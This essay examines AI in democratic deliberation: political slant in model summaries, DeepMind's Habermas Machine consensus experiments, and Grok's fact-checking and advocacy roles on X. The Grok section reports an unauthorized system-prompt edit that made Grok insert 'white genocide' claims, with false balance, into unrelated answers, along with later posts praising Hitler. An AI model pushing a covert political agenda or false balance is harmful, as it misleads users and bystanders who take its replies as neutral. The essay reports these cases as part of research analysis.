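Models may tend to make political text more centrist. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to summarize 1,000 news articles in four styles: faithful, centrist, left-leaning and right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labeled each summary as left, center or right. When a summary didn't have the requested slant, it was usually labeled centrist and rarely the opposite slant. Right-leaning summaries were the hardest to get. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the requested slant 85% of the time for the left and 61% for the right, compared with 95% and 83% for Grok 4. The rates for Qwen 3, a smaller open model, were only 12% and 7%.

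Much of the apparent drift in faithful summaries could come from the evaluator. In the clearest cases, only 38% to 44% of these summaries got the same label as the original article, when guessing would match a third. But the labels are hard to reproduce even from complete articles. The best of the nine models matched the published label only 48% of the time, and Gemini, like the other commercial models, called too many articles centrist. Having human readers compare each article with its summary would be a better test of drift.

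Other studies have found different results. Huang and colleagues found that models combining several articles gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. Both results could be right, because a summary can select the partisan points and then state them mildly. Choosing what to include is a separate step from choosing how to word it, so checking one reveals little about the other.

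Models sometimes add their own slant, too. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) studied how 27 mostly older systems summarized BBC articles in one sentence, counting a summary as "framed" if it steered readers toward one interpretation. A human wrote that a study had found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages, while a model called this a "growing scandal". Larger models often framed the news more than the human writers did, especially in politics, where about 53% of the human summaries were already framed. A single sentence forces a writer to choose an emphasis, so longer summaries may show less framing.

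If these findings are taken at face value, models tone down partisan writing and sometimes make plain reporting livelier. Both changes would make different sources sound more alike. A system that writes a statement for a group to approve has a reason to look for middle ground, but a summarizer does not.

None of these three studies used public comments, but a council could test for the problem cheaply. It could ask residents to mark how strongly they feel on a scale from 1 to 5, give the councilors only the summary, and have them guess the average for each side.

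## Summarizer: the Habermas Machine and statements written for a group to approve

The Habermas Machine condenses people's opinions into a statement and then asks them to approve it. Google DeepMind built it to help people with opposing views find agreement, and named it after Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. A group of about five people spends roughly 15 minutes on each question:

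1. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The system uses the predicted rankings to simulate a ranked-choice election and shows people the winner. In the main experiments it ran this process several times, so people had more than one statement to choose from.
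5. People rate and rank these statements, and a real election picks one.
6. Each person writes a private critique of it.
7. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 with the critiques added, and people rank the revised statements.
8. Each person chooses between the winning original statement and the winning revised one.

The developers trained the first model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on earlier participants' rankings. People know that an algorithm writes the statements, and they never talk to each other.

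### Three people and three statements

Suppose Joan, Mark and Nisha are discussing whether to lower the voting age to 16. Joan is in favor because 16-year-olds pay tax. Mark is against it because they lack experience. Nisha would like to see it tried in local elections first. The first model writes three candidates:

- A: We should lower the voting age to 16, because people who pay tax should have a vote.
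- B: We should try votes at 16 in local elections and then review the results.
- C: Young people should have more influence on politics.

The second model then predicts these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | A | B | C |
| Mark | C | B | A |
| Nisha | B | C | A |

Counting only first choices would give a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Mark and Nisha prefer B to A, and Joan and Nisha prefer B to C, so B beats each of the others two to one and wins. The method also has a rule for loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Similar statements don't split the vote, so B wouldn't lose just because the model had written two slightly different versions of it.

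A wrong prediction about one person can change the result. If the model predicted that Joan would see a trial as stalling and rank B last, C would beat B two to one. C would also beat A, and the group would get a statement that doesn't mention the voting age.

Suppose B wins, and Mark complains in his critique that it leaves out his reason. The revised statement might be:

> Most of us would support a trial of votes at 16 in local elections. One of us thinks that 16-year-olds lack experience, but would accept a trial if someone reviewed how it went.

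### The 2024 experiments

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues set up 75 groups of six and picked one person in each at random to be the mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Groups preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators weren't professionals, and neither they nor the AI received critiques, so an experienced mediator might do better.

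Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, compared the statements and found the AI's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their judgments showed no detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The AI's clearest advantage was therefore in winning approval rather than in these two qualities, which matter most in a summarizer.

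Groups were also less divided afterwards. The agreement score is the larger side's share minus the smaller side's, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The score didn't change among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, but they didn't talk to each other either, so the experiment doesn't compare the AI with an ordinary discussion. Views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's, which suggests that any good mediator might have this effect.

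The researchers then ran a small online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. It met for three hours in total and heard no experts. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. The new opinions weren't necessarily better informed, though, because the system doesn't check facts, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement.

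Minority views did well by the researchers' measure. Software placed every opinion and statement on a line between "yes" and "no", and the researchers estimated how much each side had influenced the statement's position. The minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to its size, and 0.36 in the revised ones. DeliberationBank measured something different, so this result isn't directly comparable with its finding that summaries represented minority opinions less well. A position on the line doesn't show which reasons a statement includes, so a vague statement like C might land near the middle without containing anyone's argument.

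The extra weight didn't stop people from moving toward the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds that began with a disagreement, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### When condensing becomes proposing

A summary is wrong if it misreports what people said, but a proposal is put to people for them to adopt, so it can include things nobody has said. The revised statement about the voting age is partly a summary and partly a proposal. Nisha asked for a trial, but Joan didn't, and Mark never said he would accept one. So the trial is Nisha's stated view, a guess at Joan's and a proposed compromise for Mark. He may well like it, but a parliamentary committee that read the statement before he did would mistake the compromise for his opinion.

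A summary becomes a proposal when it contains a position that no contributor has expressed. In their January 2026 assessment of the system, Tessler and colleagues say that an AI mediator could suggest a plan that nobody in the group had raised. They describe its outputs as proposals, which people can criticize, revise and reject. That seems acceptable as long as people do get to reject them and readers can tell an approved statement from a draft. Skipping the vote and publishing the draft as the group's view would be a serious failure.

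A system that proposes needs people's approval, but approval is a different standard from faithfulness:

| | Choosing for approval | Choosing for faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Question for each person | Do you agree with this statement? | Does it report your view correctly? |
| A reason that others reject | Likely to drop out | Stays in, as one person's reason |
| Typical failure | A vague text that everyone accepts | An accurate list that settles nothing |
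| Best use | Drafting a joint position | Informing someone else's decision |

In the experiments, people reported whether they personally agreed with a statement. Joan would probably reject one that said 16-year-olds lack experience, and Mark would probably reject one that said taxpayers should have a vote. Choosing statements for their approval therefore favors those that leave out both reasons. The committee would learn that the group wants a trial, but not what its members disagree about or what evidence might change their minds.

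One statement can still meet both standards. Joan can accept "one of us thinks that 16-year-olds lack experience" because Mark does think so. Tessler and colleagues similarly say in both papers that a group statement doesn't have to express a single view, and that people may endorse one that describes their disagreement fairly. The outside raters also judged the statements informative, which is some evidence that they weren't vague.

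The experiments don't show how often the statements left out reasons. Researchers could test this by reconstructing each person's view from the statement alone, as Cunningham and colleagues did with parliamentary debates. If statements chosen for approval gave much worse reconstructions than statements of the same length chosen for faithfulness, officials shouldn't use them as summaries, however popular they were.

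### What contributors can correct

The Habermas Machine shows contributors the statement and asks for their objections before anyone else relies on it. Mark would immediately notice that the statement describes him as accepting a trial, and there would still be time to correct it.

There is good evidence that the critiques help. People preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, then ranked statements from a version of the system that received them and from one that didn't. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length.

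Voting protects an individual less well. Joan and Nisha could outvote Mark two to one on the sentence about him. A majority can reasonably decide which statement the group adopts, but it can't decide what Mark thinks. The system could ask each person separately whether the statement reports their view correctly, and send the sentence about them back for correction if they say no. Mark could then block a false claim about himself without being able to veto the trial.

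People also can't vote for a statement they never see. If the wrong prediction about Joan had eliminated B, the group would not have known that a statement about a trial existed. Nisha could ask for one in her critique, which is one reason to let people write as well as vote.

Contributors also can't correct a mistake they all share. If all three believed that no country had ever let 16-year-olds vote, they would probably approve a statement containing that claim. Someone acting as an information provider would have to tell them that Austria does, preferably before they wrote their opinions.

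The same safeguard could improve ordinary consultations. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) wants organizers to show people how an AI categorized their comments and let them flag misrepresentations. He imagines a state that receives 15,000 responses about healthcare in English, Spanish and Mandarin. The AI's report merges Spanish speakers' concerns about undocumented residents into a general category, "access and affordability". It also presents a split between supporters of rural clinics and urban hospitals as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure".

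Contributors would probably catch the first of these errors, because someone who wrote about undocumented residents would see that the category left out their point. The false agreement is harder to catch. A supporter of rural clinics doesn't know how many people share their view, and might believe that most others really did agree. Publishing the number of comments on each side would help, provided that someone checked the counts against a sample of the originals.

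### Fishkin's trilemma and groups of a thousand

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democratic reforms struggle to achieve three goals together: political equality, where everyone's voice counts the same; inclusion, where as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, where people think carefully about the issue. Mass voting gives equality and inclusion but little deliberation. Online forums can offer inclusion and deliberation, but organized groups may dominate them. A small assembly chosen by lottery can offer equality and deliberation, but it leaves almost everyone out. In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues conclude that AI mediation shows promise for easing this "trilemma" but needs much more testing.

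On equality, they find possible sources of unfairness at every stage. The first model might not write a candidate that suits the minority, because the only safeguard for variety was a rule against exact duplicates. The second model might predict some people's rankings less accurately, such as those who write in non-standard English. This matters because the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. The voting rule is easier to inspect, and organizers could change it to give minorities more weight. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions about them so they can correct mistakes. If Joan saw that the system had ranked a trial last for her, she could fix it in a few seconds.

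Inclusion requires much larger groups than the groups of five in the experiments. With 1,000 opinions, the system might produce short, bland statements, and nobody could easily check whether it had made up some of the opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose working in stages. A hundred virtual tables of ten people would each agree on a statement. The system would then combine these statements in clusters of ten, and finally combine the ten resulting statements into one. People could inspect the statements at each stage.

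This could still lose a minority that is spread thinly. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people oppose a plan, one at each table. If every table's statement leaves out its only opponent, the later stages will not receive the objection, and the final statement could report unanimous support. If the same 100 people filled ten tables, ten statements would oppose the plan. Passing on the number of dissenters and their reasons with each statement would keep the objection from being lost. Critiques also become harder to use at this size, because the system would have to summarize 1,000 of them, with the same risks.

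The system also assumes that people write what they think, but someone who wants a lower voting age might pretend to hold a more extreme view to shift the compromise. Rankings limit what people gain by exaggerating how strongly they like an option, though Tessler and colleagues say the effects of strategic behavior are hard to predict. People may also behave differently when a real law depends on the result.

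The evidence on trust is mixed. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants said they had influenced the outcome in most rounds, and they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But they had already agreed to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if an AI facilitated it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. That study asked about willingness and didn't test an AI's statements, so a good experience might change some minds. But if skeptics stay away, the group will be unrepresentative from the start.

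### Objections to the design

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system's design contains a narrow idea of democracy because it overvalues agreement, confines participation to a private space and leaves people to write and evaluate opinions while the machine brings them together. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes a related point from Volpe, who reads Habermas as treating consensus as a precondition for good discourse rather than the aim of deliberation.

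The developers reply that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". This answers part of the criticism, since the system can produce such statements. But it still selects them by predicted approval, so whether it describes a disagreement or covers it up depends on what people seem likely to accept. A separate score for faithfulness would address the criticism more directly.

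The developers largely concede the point about private participation. They say that people who never meet may miss the chance to build trust and empathy, and that how much this affects the result is an open question. Privacy also has advantages, because confident speakers can't dominate and people may admit to unpopular opinions. Whether meeting or privacy matters more probably depends on the purpose. Neighbors in a dispute have more need to meet than 1,000 strangers commenting on a tax, because they have to live with each other afterward.

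Another objection is about where such systems belong. According to Enríquez and colleagues, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept at a distance from formal democratic decisions but can strengthen informal public life, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. The developers also cite them on the risk that wrong predictions make the simulated election unfair. In the system's defense, that election only decides which statements people see, and people then vote themselves. The developers say the system isn't meant to produce binding policies, but they suggest using it to scale up deliberative polls and, more speculatively, to negotiate the wording of laws and treaties, where a draft can shape the outcome without being binding. The closer a statement comes to an official decision, the more important it is that people can see the rejected statements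 and write their own.

Many deliberative democrats would object even if every prediction were right, because they think processing people's input, however accurately, can't replace having people justify their views to one another. Joan, Mark and Nisha gave their reasons to a machine, and none of them had to answer another person's objection. Pressly, in *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, asks more broadly how AI affects the experience of citizenship and civic education, and what people may lose or gain when machines become their partners in deliberation.

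The reply is that participants do exchange views, though indirectly. Mark's critique changes a text that Joan then has to consider, and participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. This is an improvement on a consultation made up of letters nobody answers, but it is a weaker defense if the system replaces a meeting where people would have talked. A trial could give some groups the Habermas Machine and others an hour of discussion with a trained facilitator, then ask everyone to state the best argument against their own view. If the groups with the machine did as well, the objection would matter much less in practice.

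### Helping people write the statement themselves

Some critics want AI to support this work without taking it over. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, which accepts that the 2024 findings are statistically sound, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Enríquez and colleagues recommend that people validate whatever an AI writes, that the AI offer several options so that the first one doesn't anchor the discussion, and that its help be optional. People already validate the Habermas Machine's statements, and in the main experiments it gave them several to choose from. Its developers also suggest that a human facilitator could use it for first drafts and edit them before the group sees them. The facilitator could then restore a missing reason, but could also add a slant.

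Michiel Bakker, who helped lead the work on the Habermas Machine, has since worked on two systems that divide the work differently. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built one of them, Habermolt, to study what they call "AI-delegated deliberation", in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. This saves people even more time, but it could weaken the safeguard of having contributors review the statement. If Mark's agent wrote his critique and approved the final statement for him, he might never find out that the statement described him as accepting a trial.

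Agora, an early-stage platform by Bakker, Gokhale and Roy (2026), leaves more of the work to people. Language models organize what real people have said about a policy, and users practice finding consensus by proposing and revising recommendations. On a platform like this, Nisha would have to write the compromise about local elections herself and find out whether Mark could accept it.

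## All three roles at once: Grok in public arguments on X

People who use the Habermas Machine know what it will do, but Grok's role isn't settled in advance. Elon Musk's company xAI added the chatbot to the social network X in March 2025. Anyone can tag @grok in a reply to a post, and its answer appears in the same thread, where everyone in the argument can read it. People ask the same account to check a claim, back them up or summarize a long quarrel.

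### What people ask Grok to do

Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) report in *Grok in the Wild* that users posted more than 7.1 million requests to Grok in the last week of August 2025. They collected 41,735 English-language interactions from August to November 2025 and had an AI model sort them by the role Grok played. In 34.6%, Grok was an "Oracle" that answered a question. In 19.4% it was an "Advocate" that supported a user in a disagreement, in 12.2% an "Adversary" that a user argued against, and in 11.2% a "Truth Arbiter" that decided whether a disputed claim was true. The last three roles all involve a dispute, and together they make up more than 40% of the interactions. Arguing was much rarer in the chatbot logs that Zu studied, though the two studies sorted messages differently.

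One interaction can involve several roles. A user repeatedly asked Grok for lists of ten anti-vaccine campaigners who had died of COVID-19. Each request was for information, but the user was making an argument with the lists.

Requests for summaries seem to be rarer. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 requests from Grok's first three months on X, and only 4.4% asked it to explain, summarize or translate a particular text, image or video. Some users ask for a much broader summary, such as the most common opinions on all of X about a news event. Readers can't check the answer against the millions of posts it is supposed to represent.

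### Grok as a fact-checker

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, and the professionals agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) cite a newer version of the study with 188 posts, where the figures were 57.9% and 59.3%, respectively.

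In the newer figures, Grok agrees with a professional about as often as two professionals agree with each other. But the experts often disagree, so this test can't distinguish well between a good checker and a mediocre one. Grok and Perplexity also gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so a user who dislikes one bot's answer can sometimes get one they prefer from the other.

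Grok often confirms that a post is true, which other fact-checkers rarely do. Wack and Warren analyzed 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, and Grok judged 51.4% of the posts that got a clear verdict to be true. X's volunteer fact-checking program, Community Notes, displays only notes that call a post misleading, and only about 8% of professional fact-checkers' verdicts are "true". Someone who doubts an accurate post therefore gets little help elsewhere. Grok also typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared more than seven hours after the first request.

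However, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the others mentioned unnamed reports or searches, so their readers had to trust Grok.

That is a problem when Grok is wrong about breaking news. In June 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, shared photos of National Guard troops, and Grok told one user that they came from the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. The photos were real, and the San Francisco Chronicle had published them. According to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, people used such answers in arguments for hours before Grok corrected itself, and one posted a screenshot of a Grok reply with the words "You're sharing fake photos". Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies get 20 views or fewer in two days, but a screenshot can reach many more people. Grok's record was still mixed during the 2026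 conflict in the Middle East, when, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), some replies missed manipulated material and others correctly cited professional fact-checkers.

People may also call on Grok to avoid abuse. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users made through Grok with 50 they made themselves. Personal attacks followed 72% of the direct corrections and none of those made through Grok. The sample is small, and people chose whether to involve Grok, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

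### One referee for each party

A fact-checking bot is useful in a public argument only if both sides accept its verdicts. Rand reports that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok for fact-checks, and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Both bots rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, so Republicans did not get friendlier verdicts from Grok.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks changed people's beliefs about as much as professional ones do. Responses split by party when people knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok's reputation may matter more here than its wording, because the two sides approved of its unlabeled answers almost equally in a study by Stray and colleagues. However, those answers were about values.

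Some of the division may be about AI in general. The University of Colorado's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes experiments from 2020 and 2022, before Grok existed. In them, AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both.

### The South Africa replies of May 2025

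On May 14, 2025, a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of Baltimore Orioles player Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered and then discussed attacks on white farmers in South Africa, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). A question about how often HBO had changed its name got a similar reply. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* quotes Grok's reply to someone who asked it to confirm the salary of another player, Max Scherzer. Grok wrote, "The claim of 'white genocide' in South Africa is highly debated," and added that some people argue white farmers face disproportionate violence.

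When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with "white genocide", it answered that it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, according to SpaceDaily. The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each request. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", and whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process. xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

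The Henderson reply began well, because the podcast wanted information and got it. The breaches came afterwards:

- **Information provider.** Someone at xAI, and not the podcast, had chosen the second topic. That was a breach of neutrality even if every sentence about farmers was true. In the Scherzer reply, "highly debated" was also false balance, because there is no good evidence of a genocide of white South Africans. Giving the arguments against the claim later in the reply would not fully repair that.
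- **Summarizer.** Phrases such as "some argue" present the text as a summary of a debate. Readers couldn't tell how many people held each view, or why Grok was summarizing this debate at all.
- **Participant.** Whoever changed the prompt was using Grok to push a political topic without saying so. Grok disclosed the instruction only when a user asked, and xAI did not confirm the change until the next day.

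Grok stopped within a few hours, and many of the replies were deleted. Deleting a misleading reply keeps new readers from seeing it but does nothing for people who have already read it. A correction in the same threads would have reached at least some of them.

xAI then began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on changes, according to IT-Online. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. Outsiders can now spot an instruction like the one in May, provided that the published prompt is the one in use. But a prompt doesn't show what a model learned in training, and publication did not prevent further trouble. Later in 2025, xAI had to delete posts in which Grok praised Hitler, an episode that Mei and colleagues also cite.

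### Which duty governs a mixed reply

The South Africa replies are a fairly easy case, since nobody had asked for the political part. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) includes a harder one. A user asked Grok which of the leading candidates in Nigeria's 2023 presidential election, Bola Tinubu, Peter Obi or Atiku Abubakar, it would choose as a Nigerian voter, based only on competence, capacity and credibility. Grok answered, "Based on available records, Peter Obi stands out for competence and credibility," and gave him "a narrow edge". The reply summarizes three careers, makes factual claims about them and endorses a politician.

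There are at least three possible rules for such replies:

| Rule | The baseball question | The Nigerian question |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest duty applies to the whole reply | Give the statistics and stop | Compare the three records, with sources, and choose nobody |
| The role the user asked for applies | Give the statistics and stop | Choose a candidate and give reasons that others can check |
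| The system must announce a change of role | Give the statistics, then label anything political and say who wanted it there | Set out the records, then mark the choice as an opinion |

The strictest-duty rule protects bystanders, who may rely on a reply for a purpose its author never intended. But the roles' duties can conflict even when neither is stricter. If people in a thread repeat the false claim that no country lets 16-year-olds vote, a summarizer has to report it and an information provider has to correct it. The rule would also stop Grok from openly helping anyone argue, which is a large part of what people want from it.

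In a private chat, only the person who asked reads the answer, so following their request would probably be enough. On X, the user's opponent reads it too. The Quint describes a thread in India where a user asked Grok to check someone's post about schooling. Grok replied that there was "no agenda, just numbers talking", and the poster shared a screenshot. Grok could check the numbers but not the poster's motives. When a user asks for a fact-check but wants an ally, everyone else in the thread sees what looks like an impartial verdict.

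Announcing the change would help those other readers and take only a few words. But the rule is too permissive by itself. Grok could have written "xAI has asked me to add something about South Africa" and carried on, which would have been honest but would still have put a political advertisement in an answer about baseball.

A combination works better. The request should limit which roles Grok may take, Grok should mark any change between them, and each part of the reply should then meet the duties of its own role. If the request is ambiguous, Grok should act as an information provider. The Nigerian reply might then read:

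> Tinubu was governor of Lagos before he became president in 2023, Atiku was vice president for eight years, and Obi was governor of Anambra (a source for each follows). You asked me to choose, so the rest is opinion. I would put Obi slightly ahead because I give a clean record more weight than experience in national office.

The word "opinion" comes just before the endorsement, where it is harder to crop out of a screenshot. Someone who values experience more can see where they disagree. A company could still decide that its chatbot should never choose between candidates, which would rule out the last sentence.

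### Whether roles are stable enough to regulate

All of this assumes that somebody can tell which role Grok is playing, but the role can change after Grok has written its answer. An accurate statistic becomes part of an argument when a user quotes it against someone. Mei and colleagues found that Grok sometimes became an "Adversary" just because its answer suited one side and the others then treated it as an opponent. When they sorted interactions by hand, they often disagreed about whether a user wanted information or support for their side of an argument. If trained researchers can't always tell, a regulator will have trouble too, and a company could excuse a slanted answer by calling it advocacy afterwards.

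But people often change roles, and they have ways of marking the change. In many assemblies, a chair who wants to argue for a motion hands over the chair until the vote. Newspapers print "Opinion" above a column. We still expect chairs to be impartial, even though they have opinions. Marking the role also gives a regulator something to enforce. If Grok labels a passage as a fact-check, the regulator can judge it as one without guessing the intent, and the company can't later call it advocacy.

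Roles also seem to be more stable than the objection suggests. Two pairs of coders reached agreement scores of 0.78 and 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI model that sorted the full sample agreed with people about as well (0.76). A system could probably recognize the role a user wants about as reliably as a trained person. When it can't tell whether a user wants information or material for an argument, accurate facts with sources would serve both purposes. People are responsible for what they later do with an accurate answer, as they are when they quote an encyclopedia.

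The comparison with people is weaker in that Grok would announce its change of role from the same account and in the same voice. When a human chair steps down to argue, someone else presides, and everyone in the room can see the difference. Two accounts, one that only checks facts and one that argues on request, would be closer to the human practice, and users would choose a role by tagging the matching account.

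An experiment could compare these options by showing people the same reply mixing fact and opinion without labels, with labels, or split between two accounts, and asking them which sentences were opinion. If labels didn't help people identify the opinions, there would be much less reason for the announcement rule, and it would be safer to keep opinions out of public fact-checks.
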